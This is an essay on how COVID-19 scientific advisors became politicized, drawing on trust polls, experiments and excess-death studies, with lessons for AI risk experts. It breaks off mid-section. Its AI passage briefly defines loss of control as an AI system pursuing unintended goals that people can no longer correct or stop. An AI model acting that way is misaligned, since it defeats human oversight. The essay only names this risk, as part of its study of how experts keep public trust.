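# What AI risk experts can learn from the politicization of pandemic scientific advisors

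## What is a politicized scientific advisor?

A scientific advisor is a researcher or official who gives a government evidence or recommendations for its decisions. Some hold permanent posts in agencies. Others keep their university jobs and sit on advisory bodies, which are standing or temporary committees. These committees became a regular part of government after the Second World War, when states began funding research on a large scale. Their members read the published research and tell officials what it supports, as the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2021) explains in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*. They rarely run new studies for the committee.

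A scientific question or expert becomes politicized when people judge it by political loyalty. People accept or reject a politicized advisor's advice largely because of the side they think the advisor is on. Most people had never heard of the pandemic advisors before 2020. During COVID-19, the advisors appeared on television next to presidents and prime ministers, governments closed schools and businesses partly on their advice, and many people began to judge them the way they judge politicians. Advisors can bring this on themselves by campaigning, but it can also happen to those who only answer a minister's questions, because opponents can misreport the findings or attack the person who presents them.

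### The main people and bodies

Anthony Fauci, an immunologist, directed the U.S. National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from 1984 to 2022 and advised presidents of both parties. In January 2020, the Trump administration set up the White House Coronavirus Task Force to run the federal response. Its members included Fauci, cabinet officials and Deborah Birx, the physician who coordinated its work, so it was not an independent committee. *Improve how science advice is provided to governments* (Pielke Jr., 2023) lists the United States among the few countries that had no formal system for high-level science advice and relied on political appointees.

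The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the federal public health agency. Its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, recommends who should get which vaccines. An earlier controversy began in 1976, after a swine flu outbreak at an army base. The committee recommended making a vaccine but not yet giving it to anyone. The CDC director then polled the members by telephone, and they agreed that the whole country should be immunized. About 40 million Americans got the shot, the pandemic never came, and the vaccine turned out to raise the risk of a rare nerve disease.

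The British government convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) in a crisis. In 2020 the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, co-chaired it. Scientists who disagreed with the government's approach formed a rival group, Independent SAGE, an example of what Pielke calls "shadow" science advice.

### Politicization and polarization

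Polarization occurs when supporters of different parties move toward opposing views on a question. The usual American measure is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular answer. In October 2025, for instance, Pew Research Center found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, a gap of 25 points.

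Politicization and polarization often occur together, but politicians can politicize a subject well before the public is divided over it, and can even politicize advice before the public has seen it. In 2020, the CDC drafted 17 pages of recommendations for reopening the country, and President Trump, under pressure from business, refused to adopt them. *Civility as Public-Mindedness During COVID-19* treats this as a clear case of politicization.

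*Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* (Hart, Chinn and Soroka, 2020) analyzed 6,985 American newspaper and network television stories from March to May 2020. It used a narrow measure of politicization: how often a story mentioned politicians. In newspapers, these mentions jumped between March 6 and March 13 and stayed high, and from the middle of the month they outnumbered mentions of scientists. Coverage of global warming had taken many years to reach a slightly lower level. Network television had no such jump. The paper also compared the words surrounding Republicans with those surrounding Democrats and found marked differences from the first month, so coverage in the American press became politicized and polarized at almost the same time.

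In early 2020, Canadian politicians made the pandemic the main subject of politics, but the parties' supporters still agreed on how serious it was. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) examined the tweets of 292 members of the federal parliament and found that from early March all three main parties turned to the virus and away from their usual subjects. None of the 1,260 tweets that mentioned COVID-19 played down the danger. A survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April found no significant difference between Liberal, Conservative and New Democratic supporters in how serious they thought the virus was, after allowing for ideology and demographics. People with consistently right-wing beliefs did rate it somewhat less serious than people on the left.

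Merkley and colleagues attribute the agreement to elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or media figures about what supporters should think of an issue or a person. Few people can check a claim about a new virus, so most adopt the opinion of a leader they already trust, or repeat it to show which side they belong to. This doesn't harm consensus when the leaders of all parties send the same signal, but it divides the public when their signals differ. Elite cues are a good explanation of how a split could happen, but one comparison between two countries can't establish it, and the Canadian data stop after a few weeks.

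### Why people can credit the knowledge and doubt the motives

Researchers usually divide trust in an expert into competence (does this person know the subject?), honesty (will this person tell the truth when it is awkward?) and goodwill (does this person care what happens to people like me?). Scientists are rated much higher on competence than on the other two. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that 78% thought scientists qualified to do important research, while 57% thought most of them honest and 56% thought most of them concerned about people's well-being. Only 11% called scientists dishonest. The remaining respondents chose the midpoint of the scale, which looks more like suspended judgment than hostility.

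The difference makes sense because a degree and a senior post are decent evidence that someone knows virology, but they don't show a stranger whom the virologist wants to please. Advice also involves value judgments. Pamuk points out that a committee that declares the evidence on masks "sufficient" has already decided whether it would be worse to recommend useless masks or to withhold useful ones. A parent can accept every infection figure an advisor presents and still think the advisor gave too little weight to the harm of closing schools.

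An experiment by Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024), in *'Follow the science'*, measured how much each part matters. In February 2022 about 1,500 people in Britain and the United States saw pairs of invented scientists who advised the government on COVID-19, and chose which of the two they would trust more for information. The descriptions varied in eight respects:

- Respondents chose a scientist with high-quality work 62% of the time and one with low-quality work 34% of the time, the largest effect in the experiment.
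- Great concern for ordinary people's lives, compared with little, added 13 points, and always admitting when the evidence contradicted an earlier claim, compared with rarely, added 12.
- Respondents chose a scientist who relied on the evidence alone 61% of the time, and one who adjusted decisions to politicians' beliefs 40% of the time.

Independence from politicians therefore mattered more than either concern or candor. A weakness of the experiment is that people were told whether a scientist had given in to politicians. With a real advisor, they have to judge that for themselves, and party loyalty can strongly influence their judgment. *The belief that politics drive scientific research & its impact on COVID-19 risk assessment* (2021) found that people who believed that politics drives research discounted the advice of Fauci and Birx, saw less risk in the virus and took fewer precautions.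 This is a correlation, and some of them may have disliked the precautions before they doubted the scientists.

### Pielke's four roles

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Pielke classified advisors by what they try to do, and much of the later discussion of pandemic advice uses his terms. He asks whether experts only hand over knowledge or also work with decision-makers on how it bears on their choices, and what place experts have in a democracy. According to a review of the book in American Scientist, Pielke gives two answers to the second question. In the view he names after James Madison, experts are one more interest group and argue for their side. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, they clarify the options so that others can choose. Combining the two possible answers to each question gives four roles.

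The pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in what policymakers do with them. A virologist who uploaded the genetic sequences of new variants to a public database and never spoke to an official would come close to this. In a University of Colorado (2023) podcast, Pielke himself doubted that anyone like this exists.

The science arbiter answers factual questions that decision-makers ask, and doesn't tell them what to prefer. In ALLEA's 2022 interview *It Is Really Important for Experts to Know When They Are Helping*, Pielke gave the example of asking how many people currently have COVID-19. He also cites the expert committees that review vaccines before approval, and naturalsciences.ch gives Switzerland's Covid-19 task force as an example of the role.

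An issue advocate uses evidence to argue for one policy. In October 2020 three professors, Jay Bhattacharya, Sunetra Gupta and Martin Kulldorff, published the Great Barrington Declaration, which urged governments to let people at low risk live normally while protecting the vulnerable. Other scientists responded the same month with the John Snow Memorandum, which argued for continued restrictions. Both groups openly acted as issue advocates.

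The honest broker lays out the policy options and leaves the choice to others. Pielke's pandemic example is the question of what a government might do to keep the elderly safer. An honest broker would answer with options such as regular tests for care home staff, limits on visits, and early vaccination, and explain the benefits and drawbacks of each.

Pielke regards all four roles as legitimate but objects to a fifth, the "stealth issue advocate", who argues for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or science arbiter. *Making sense of science in policy and politics* calls this the fastest route to pathological politicization. The trust experiment gives some reason to agree, since the pose invites the suspicion that politics has distorted the evidence, and that suspicion lowered trust in the fictional scientists more than anything except poor work.

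Pamuk's argument is a problem for this scheme. If even a factual answer depends on a view about which error is worse, then no science arbiter is fully neutral, and a committee that tries hard to be neutral will give less useful advice. SAGE, for example, did not seriously consider a lockdown in the first months of 2020, partly because members believed the public and politicians would not accept one. That was a political judgment inside what looked like scientific advice, though nobody had to be dishonest to make it. Pielke's roles are probably best read as commitments an advisor can make and others can check. Many pandemic advisors had no such commitment. By Pielke's account, they often did not know whether their job was to answer questions, recommend a course or defend the government's decision in the media. The public was also divided over what scientists should do. Axios' *Americans are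 divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports a 2024 Pew survey in which 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates and 48% wanted them to stay out.

### AI risk experts and the pandemic comparison

AI risk experts are researchers, evaluators and policy specialists who study or warn about serious harm from advanced AI. They work in universities, nonprofits, governments and AI companies. Most of their warnings concern either misuse or loss of human control. Misuse means that someone uses a capable AI model to cause harm they otherwise couldn't, for example by making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. Other researchers focus on harm that AI already causes, for example through biased decisions. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow,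 Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that the two camps are much less clearly divided than their public disputes suggest. Few people in either camp hold an official advisory post like Fauci's.

People began comparing AI risk to the pandemic within its first months, but the early comparisons had little to do with the credibility of experts. By June 2020 the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna had published *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, an essay about institutions. Krakovna wrote that Western governments had at least a month's warning from China and mostly wasted it, and that people who called for early action looked panicky while those who dismissed the virus looked prudent. Krakovna expected the same with AI. That month Andrew Critch and David Krueger warned in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that the safety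 of advanced AI could itself become a partisan issue, but they based this on climate change, not the pandemic.

The economist Tyler Cowen compared researchers who warn about AI to the public health experts of the pandemic. His Bloomberg column, reprinted as *Second-guess AI 'experts'* (2023), appeared in May 2023, soon after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about AI. Cowen argues that America botched testing, kept schools closed too long and did needless economic damage while public health experts "often had the dominant voice". Their training, in his view, had taught them to put safety above everything else, and Fauci had conceded, "I'm not an economist." Cowen feared that the country was about to repeat the error of "trusting the wrong experts". He argues that people who build AI know how it works, but that social scientists should judge its effects on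 jobs, on rivalry with China and on the balance of power among institutions. He adds that the worried researchers had offered no systematic account of costs and benefits.

Cowen explicitly did not question Hinton's intentions or expertise, but argued that Hinton's competence covered less than the public assumed. Fauci, by contrast, met suspicion of his motives. Cowen's argument about the pandemic is better supported for Britain than for the United States. A parliamentary report found that British science advice relied on public health and neglected economics, whereas in the United States, if Pielke is right, political appointees did much of the advising. Cowen's argument about AI depends heavily on what Cowen calls priors, beliefs held before the evidence comes in. Cowen states these priors, which are that decentralized societies are robust and that intellectuals convince themselves of doom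 too easily. Cowen also admits that the question of who the real experts are "isn't quite answerable".

Since then, people have used the comparison for opposite purposes. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* criticizes AI oversight for the same overconfidence and emergency powers that the institute objected to during COVID-19. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post on a forum for people who work on AI risks, describes how public health went from a neutral subject to a partisan one and asks how AI safety can avoid the same outcome.

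## How far did trust in scientists split by party, and did politicians cause it?

Before the pandemic, Republicans trusted scientists almost as much as Democrats did. The clearest record of what happened next comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the latest survey, of 5,111 adults from October 20 to 26, 2025. The table shows the percentage of each party, including independents who lean toward it, who had at least a fair amount of confidence.

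| Date | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 82 | 91 | 9 |
| April 2020 | 85 | 91 | 6 |
| November 2020 | 77 | 91 | 14 |
| December 2021 | 63 | 90 | 27 |
| September 2022 | 63 | 89 | 26 |
| October 2023 | 61 | 86 | 25 |
| October 2024 | 66 | 88 | 22 |
| October 2025 | 65 | 90 | 25 |

The partisan gap in trust in scientists grew from 6 points to 27 in twenty months and has since stayed between 22 and 27. Nearly all of the widening came from falling trust among Republicans. The sampling error on the gap is about 3.5 points in the 2025 wave, so the small changes after 2021 may be due to chance, but the earlier jump is far too large for that.

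The share of Republicans with confidence in scientists fell 8 points between April and November 2020, while Donald Trump was president. It fell another 14 points over the next 13 months, and Joe Biden was president for most of that time. Any explanation based on what Trump did in office must also account for this larger drop.

The figures for "at least a fair amount" of confidence obscure some changes among Democrats. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence rose from 43% in January 2019 to 55% in November 2020, fell to 37% by October 2023 and then recovered to 44%. Among Republicans, that share fell from 27% in April 2020 to 13% in December 2021 and was still 13% in October 2025.

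Pew's question is about motives, so a Republican who answers "not too much" may still think that scientists know their subject. The figures may also all be too high. Pew surveys a standing panel whose cumulative response rate is 3%, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage, and people who join a panel may well trust researchers more than people who refuse. This bias is less likely to have produced the change in the figures, because Pew has recruited by mail from random addresses since 2018.

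Other pollsters found a split of similar size. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) put confidence in scientists at 56% among Republicans and 82% among Democrats in May 2023. In the General Social Survey, the share of Democrats with "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community rose from 51% in 2018 to 64% in 2021, while the share of Republicans fell from 42% to 34% (Los Angeles Times, 2022). The gap between the parties more than tripled, but the national figure was 48% in both years (Burakoff, 2023). It fell to 39% in 2022. The 2021 results are less comparable with the others because the pandemic forced NORC, the research organization that runs the survey, to change its methods.

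On this stricter measure, the two parties moved in opposite directions. *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the pandemic years continued a long polarization on both sides and were not a general collapse of confidence.

Most Republicans still trust scientists, and 76% of them think government spending on scientific research is worthwhile. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found that Democrats think the partisan gap is more than twice as large as it is. An expert who makes the same mistake may give up on Republicans, most of whom are still willing to listen.

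### Medicine and the drug industry

In a survey of 14,497 adults in late 2021, the Pew Research Center (2022) found that party differences in trust were widening for both medical scientists and scientists in general. The General Social Survey also recorded a new party gap in confidence in medicine.

Views of drug companies changed even more. The share of Republicans with a positive view of the pharmaceutical industry fell from 45% in 2020 to 13% in 2023, according to Gallup polling cited in *The Strange New Politics of Science*, an essay in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology. Among Democrats, the share was 23% in both years, with a temporary rise in between. Republicans had been much friendlier to the industry than Democrats, so a long-standing dislike of it cannot explain the fall.

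The same essay cites a 28-country survey in which people trusted their own health care providers and pharmacists far more than they trusted health care executives or government leaders. This suggests that distant officials are more vulnerable to losing trust than people's own doctors.

### Republicans were once the more trusting party

Gallup's *Democratic, Republican Confidence in Science Diverges* (2021) compares surveys from 1975, when Gallup first asked Americans about their confidence in science, and 2021, when it next asked. In 1975, 72% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence. In the summer of 2021, 45% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats did. Of the 17 institutions in the 2021 survey, only the presidency and the police had a larger gap between the parties.

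The General Social Survey can date the change because its interviewers have asked about confidence in the scientific community since the early 1970s. Republicans expressed slightly more confidence than Democrats for most of that time. Accounts of when Democrats overtook them vary a little, but most put it between 2000 and 2010, at least a decade before COVID-19.

Schulman and colleagues explain the crossing by looking at who belongs to each party. For more than fifty years, women, Black Americans, rural residents, religious people, people without college degrees and working-class people have trusted scientists less than their counterparts have. These gaps barely changed, but religious voters and voters without degrees shifted toward the Republicans while graduates shifted toward the Democrats, so the parties' averages changed even where no group had changed its mind. James Druckman, a co-author,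 described the result in a lecture that the Institute for Social Research's *States of Distrust* (2026) summarizes. On a graph of states by trust in scientists and vaccination rate, those that voted Democratic in 1976 are scattered at random among those that voted Republican. When the states are grouped by their 2016 vote, Democratic states cluster at the high end of both measures and Republican states at the low end.

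This kind of sorting can't explain the fall in trust in 2020 and 2021. People changing parties doesn't alter the national share who trust scientists, which fell from 87% to 77% in Pew's surveys between April 2020 and December 2021. Sorting is also too slow to explain the 22-point fall among Republicans. Without anyone losing confidence, more than a fifth of the party's supporters would have had to leave within 20 months and be replaced by people who distrusted scientists. Many Republicans must have changed their minds. Sorting does help explain why the party was easier to turn against scientists in 2020 than it would have been in 1980, because by 2020 it contained more people whose trust was already weak.

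Some conservatives' trust in science had also changed before the pandemic. In *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (2012), the sociologist Gordon Gauchat examined the General Social Survey from 1974 to 2010 and found that group differences in trust were largely stable, except among people who called themselves conservative.

### Other countries

The 68-country survey in which people rated scientists higher on competence than on honesty also combined its questions into a trust score from 1 to 5. The average was 3.62, and the United States ranked in the top third, according to *The Surprising Truth About Trust in Science* (Pearson, 2026). Lower trust was associated with right-leaning views in Canada, Brazil, Italy and the United Kingdom. In other countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, it was associated with left-leaning views or had no connection with politics.

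That variation counts against the idea that conservatism itself produces distrust of science, because the pattern should then be the same everywhere. Niels Mede, who co-led the survey, suggests that political leaders with different agendas have encouraged skepticism among their own voters. In Canada, the parties agreed about the virus in the spring of 2020, but two or three years later right-leaning citizens trusted scientists less than left-leaning citizens did.

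Strong trust in science seems to have fallen about as much in Britain as in the United States. The share of people in Britain who trust science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026, although 84% still had at least some trust.

### What politicians said, and when opinion moved

If cues from political leaders split the public, leaders should have diverged before their supporters did. This is roughly what happened in early 2020. American politicians sent contradictory messages about the virus in the first months, and newspaper coverage was already polarized in March. *Did COVID-19 change the political communication of polarizing leaders?*, a paper about the Italian politician Matteo Salvini, reviews the early American research. It reports that the two parties' leaders briefly moved closer together around April, and that their voters' behavior converged as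 well. Pew's April 2020 survey, which found the smallest gap in the series, was taken during that period.

The agreement did not last, and may never have been strong. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* cites two polls from May 2020. In one, 92% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately. In the other, 97% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were significantly worried about the virus.

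By then, people were also attacking the experts. Twitter users called on Trump to fire Fauci, and a widely shared video accused government scientists of planning the pandemic. Beau LaFave, a Republican state legislator in Michigan, attributed protests against the lockdown to frustration with "Harvard-educated Ivy League public health experts". Yet the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Most Americans Haven't Stopped Trusting Scientists* pointed out that surveys at the time showed trust in scientists rising. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the danger and the policy months before they disagreed much about the scientists, which fits the elite-cue explanation. Good poll numbers early in a dispute therefore offer experts little reassurance, since trust was still high when the attacks began and fell much later.

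Better evidence comes from a panel study that questioned 6,514 Americans in March and April 2020 and 5,661 of them again that September and October. At the start, Republicans were less afraid of the virus than Democrats, thought it less likely to kill them and took fewer precautions. These differences all grew over the six months. Republicans who supported Trump began with weaker responses than other Republicans, and that gap also grew.

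The researchers also asked about influenza, which politicians were not fighting over. Neither party nor support for Trump affected how people judged their risk of catching it. If Trump's supporters simply worried less about illness in general, they would have worried less about influenza too. However, the study measured attitudes to the coronavirus, not trust in scientists. Trump's supporters may also have differed from other Republicans in ways that mattered only for COVID-19, such as living in places that the first wave missed.

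### An experiment in seven countries

Flores, Cole and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (2022). In August 2020 they asked 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States to rate their support for a pandemic management plan from −3 to +3. They randomly assigned each person one of two plans. One put public health first and included an 18-month lockdown, and the other put economic recovery first and had a six-month lockdown with fewer restrictions. They also randomly varied whether the plan was attributed to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization.

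Because the text of each plan stayed the same, any difference between the four versions must come from the name attached to it. Average support, counting only people who identified with one side, was:

- 1.00 when politicians from the respondent's own side proposed the plan
- 0.99 when experts proposed it
- 0.93 when a coalition of both sides proposed it
- 0.66 when politicians from the other side proposed it

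Experts were therefore no more persuasive than a person's own party, but unlike that party, they did not put off its opponents. Before showing respondents a plan, Flores and colleagues asked them how much they liked, trusted and felt warmly toward each group. On the same scale, experts averaged 1.15, politicians from the respondent's own side 0.65 and politicians from the other side −1.76. People who felt warmly toward a proposer also tended to support that proposer's plan, but this finding is only a correlation.

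Party labels had a real but modest effect. The plan's content mattered about twice as much as who proposed it, with the health plan averaging 1.26 and the economic plan 0.49. The countries also differed more than the paper's summary suggests. Party labels had the largest effect in Sweden and Italy and practically none in the United Kingdom, even though British respondents disliked the other side's politicians about as much as people elsewhere did. Strong trust in science later fell by almost half in Britain, and party signals like those in this experiment are unlikely to fully explain that drop.

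A second experiment gave a much stronger result. Between October 30 and November 15, 2020, the researchers asked 2,463 of the same American respondents to rate a plan for sharing vaccines with other countries. Democrats gave a plan an average of 1.13 when it came from Joe Biden and Democratic policymakers, and −0.15 when it came from Donald Trump and Republican policymakers. Republicans gave 1.36 to a plan from their own side and −0.05 to one from the other. This time the proposer mattered about twice as much as the content. The effect may have been larger because the survey ran through a presidential election, or because it described both candidates' positions on a question few people had considered.

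The experiment by Flores and colleagues shows that politicians can divide people over a pandemic policy merely by backing it, which is the main claim of the theory of elite cues. But it measured support for a policy on one occasion, not trust in scientists, and did not test whether a year of attacks on scientists lowers confidence in them. The researchers also presented the experts as nonpartisan and named no one like Fauci, whom many Republicans may already have placed on the other side. Four of the seven countries are Western and individualistic, and the respondents came from online panels. Flores and colleagues conclude that experts need to protect their nonpartisan status. Their data support this, and a party label would probably lose an expert the people on the other side while gaining little support among those who already agree.

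### Other explanations

Partisan media are one possible cause. *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople* (Levin, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) compared American laypeople with critical care physicians. Political ideology predicted what both groups believed about a range of treatments, even after controlling for many other factors, including the politics of the place where people lived. The division was associated with a preference for partisan cable news, but not with exposure to scientific research. Since critical care physicians also divided by politics, a lack of medical knowledge is not a good explanation for why the public did. People choose their news channels, though, so some may have held these beliefs before they heard them on television. Partisan media's influence is also compatible with an explanation based on elite cues, because broadcasters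 can give those cues too, but it shifts some of the responsibility away from officeholders.

The harm done by the restrictions is a stronger rival explanation. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication whom Pearson interviewed, argues that people often object to the policies that follow from the science, not to the science itself. On this view, a restaurant owner who lost a business to a lockdown could resent the people who recommended it without any politician's prompting. Some of the harms were large. Druckman notes that children lost more learning in states with more trust in scientists, probably because schools stayed closed longer.

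The timing only partly supports this explanation. State governments had begun to loosen the strictest rules on masks and gatherings before April 2021, but Republican confidence reached its lowest point in 2023 and has hardly recovered. Either a lasting grievance or a fixed party position would produce that pattern. Democrats also lived with closed schools and lost work, but their confidence remained near 90%. They may have thought the restrictions were worth the hardship, or have had jobs they could do from home. Pew's question doesn't measure what each respondent lost to the restrictions, so it can't separate these possibilities.

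A third possibility is that trust in scientists fell as part of a general loss of faith in institutions. Confidence in all eight groups that Pew asks about, including the police, business leaders and elected officials, declined between 2020 and 2023. Jamieson sees an institutional crisis that has also reached science. This explains the fall in the national average well, but not why Democrats' confidence in scientists barely changed.

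The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway have defended a common explanation, that conservatives distrust science because they distrust government. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology objects that Republicans' trust in government has risen and fallen with the party in the White House, while their trust in science has not. Recent data support this objection. In 2023, 37% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans thought the United States was losing ground in science. After Trump returned to office in 2025, those shares were 65% and 32%. But Republicans' confidence in scientists did not rise, perhaps because Trump was cutting research and criticizing scientists. It was 66% in October 2024 and 65% a year later.

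The essay's own explanation is that a growing part of the public is wary of any powerful institution that seems indifferent to its concerns. It borrows the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea that people can't check complex systems such as medicine, so they judge them by the representatives they meet, such as a family doctor. In 2020, the representative most people saw was an official on television. This helps explain how anger at one advisor could spread to scientists in general, and it allows that the experts' own errors may also have contributed.

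Politicians also began contributing to the split long before the pandemic. Gauchat told Pearson that from the mid-1990s some politicians saw that they could mobilize voters who had become critical of higher education, partly over its cost, by casting academics as an elite that did not represent ordinary people. If he is right, the effects of elite cues and earlier distrust are harder to separate, because politicians may have encouraged some of that distrust.

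It is less clear that Republicans had to end up on the skeptical side. Two "multiple worlds" experiments with 4,581 participants put people in separate groups where they could see what others in their group thought. The parties divided far more than in a comparison group where people couldn't see others' views, but Republicans in one group adopted positions that Republicans in another opposed. The people who gave their opinions first seem to have set the pattern. Druckman's evidence points the other way, since the Republican party had more low-trust voters and so was more likely to turn against scientists. Perhaps the makeup of the parties made one outcome more probable, and what leaders did in the first months of 2020 decided it.

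Politicians were very probably one cause of the split, but nobody yet knows how much of it they caused. There is good evidence that they divided opinion on the virus and on policy, but only indirect evidence that they drove down trust in scientists, and that evidence is weakest for 2021, when most of the fall occurred. A proper test would follow the same people's trust in scientists over time while varying what their leaders said about those scientists. Neither Flores and colleagues nor the panel study did this.

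### What the split cost

The most careful estimate of the harm comes from Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*. They matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to 2017 voter records, which gave each person's party. They used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people of each party, age group and county would have died in a normal year, and counted deaths above that number as excess. They then compared excess deaths among Republicans and Democrats of the same age in the same state during the same week.

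Until the end of March 2021, Republicans' excess death rate was 0.9 points lower than Democrats', a difference that could easily be chance. From April 2021, when every adult in both states could get a vaccine, there were about 126 deaths among Republicans and 118 among Democrats for every 100 that would normally have occurred. After adjustment, the difference was 7.7 points, making Republicans' excess death rate 43% higher. The gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost disappeared in those with the highest.

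An earlier version of the study, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), put the gap after vaccines at 10.4 points. The later estimate is better to cite.

The timing is the best argument that vaccination explains the gap. If Republicans had died more often because of poorer health or worse insurance, the gap should have appeared in the first year too. Wallace and colleagues can't rule out that such factors began to matter only later, for example when the Delta variant spread. They did not know who had been vaccinated or what each person died of, and their records cover about 83.5% of American deaths. The gap was also mainly in Ohio. In Florida, it was not statistically significant over the pandemic as a whole, and among people aged 65 to 74 in the two states, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. Results from these two states are therefore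 a weak basis for a national figure.

Their study is also about party, not trust in scientists. Druckman presented evidence on trust from a large survey project covering all fifty states. People who trusted scientists more were more likely to be vaccinated, and states with more trust had fewer COVID-19 deaths. But he also showed that a state's trust in scientists in 2020 predicts its deaths from car accidents in 1994 and 1960, which vaccines can't explain. State-level trust must therefore be partly a marker for other things that make a place safer or healthier, so its link with COVID-19 deaths is weaker evidence of causation than it first appears.

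Research elsewhere doesn't settle the matter. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, found only nine eligible studies, all in the United States or Europe. Each study looked at a single point in time, and five used data from 2020, before vaccines were widely available.

The division has since spread to vaccines unrelated to the pandemic. In July 2024, Gallup found that Republicans were 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to say childhood vaccines cause autism, and 26 points more likely to say vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent. In 2025, the CDC changed its vaccination schedules, Florida moved to end all its vaccine mandates, and several Democratic states formed their own health alliances.

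## Which of the experts' own actions cost them trust?

Politicians who attacked the pandemic's scientific advisors could often cite things the advisors had actually done. Advisors reversed themselves on masks, changed their numbers and, in at least one case, broke the law. People could hold these actions against scientists without prompting from a party leader. But it is hard to show that a particular act lowered trust, because pollsters rarely questioned the same people before and after it, and several of the controversies overlapped.

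*Trust in US Federal, State, and Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (SteelFisher et al., 2023) reports a February 2022 survey that asked 4,208 American adults for their reasons for trusting or distrusting the agencies. People with lower trust mostly said that politics influenced the agencies' recommendations and that the recommendations were inconsistent. The least trusting also complained of corporate influence and excessive restrictions. These answers are weak evidence of what caused the distrust, because someone who already disliked the CDC could have picked up any of these reasons afterward.

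### Masks and herd immunity

On February 29, 2020, the U.S. surgeon general, Jerome Adams, urged Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect the general public but that health workers needed them. On March 8, Fauci told *60 Minutes* that people had no reason to walk around wearing a mask. On April 3, the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. In June, Fauci told an interviewer that health officials had been worried about a shortage of medical masks.

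Critics concluded that the early advice against masks was a "noble lie", a falsehood told for the public's good. Fauci's defense is that the evidence changed. By April, researchers knew that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, and it was clear that the public could wear cloth coverings without taking supplies from hospitals. A private email supports his defense. In February 2020, he told a former cabinet secretary what he was also saying publicly, that a drugstore mask would do little to keep the virus out. Adams's message is harder to defend, because readers could see that it described masks as useless to them and essential to nurses.

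The reversal did no visible damage at first. Republicans' confidence in scientists was at its peak in Pew's survey later that April. In August 2021, Pew asked about changes in public health recommendations generally. Most adults said the changes made sense because knowledge keeps developing, but about half also said the changes had made them less confident in the advice. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested the effect of reversals with survey experiments about COVID-19 forecasts in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020). Playing down uncertainty increased support in the short term, but a later reversal could cancel the gain or reduce trust.

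The dispute over herd immunity was about what share of the population must be immune for the epidemic to shrink. Suppose that each infected person would infect R others if nobody were immune. Once a share p of the population is immune, each infects only R × (1 − p) others, and the epidemic shrinks when that falls below one. The threshold is therefore p = 1 − 1/R, which is 60% when R is 2.5, 75% when R is 4 and 83% when R is 6. If a vaccine prevents only a fraction e of infections, the share of people who must take it is the threshold divided by e. With an R of 6 and a vaccine that prevents 80% of infections, that share is 104%, so vaccination alone could not reach the threshold.

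Experts had good reason to raise their estimates of the herd immunity threshold as more contagious variants appeared. But Fauci gave another reason to Donald McNeil of the New York Times in *How Much Herd Immunity Is Enough?* (December 2020). Fauci had said 70 to 75% when polls showed that only half of Americans would take a vaccine. When more people became willing, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and went to 80 or 85%. He also told McNeil that nobody knew the real figure and that it probably lay between 70 and 90%.

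Fauci's figures were all scientifically defensible, but he had chosen among them partly by their likely effect on the audience, and anyone who read the interview could reasonably wonder which other numbers had been chosen that way. He could probably have given the full range without losing much trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) that adding a numerical range to an estimate reduced trust only slightly.

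### The June 2020 protest letter

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, large crowds protested across the country while many states still restricted gatherings. More than 1,200 health professionals and others signed an open letter that supported the protests as "vital to the national public health", reasoning that racism shortens lives. They wrote that their support was not "a permissive stance on all gatherings, particularly protests against stay-home orders".

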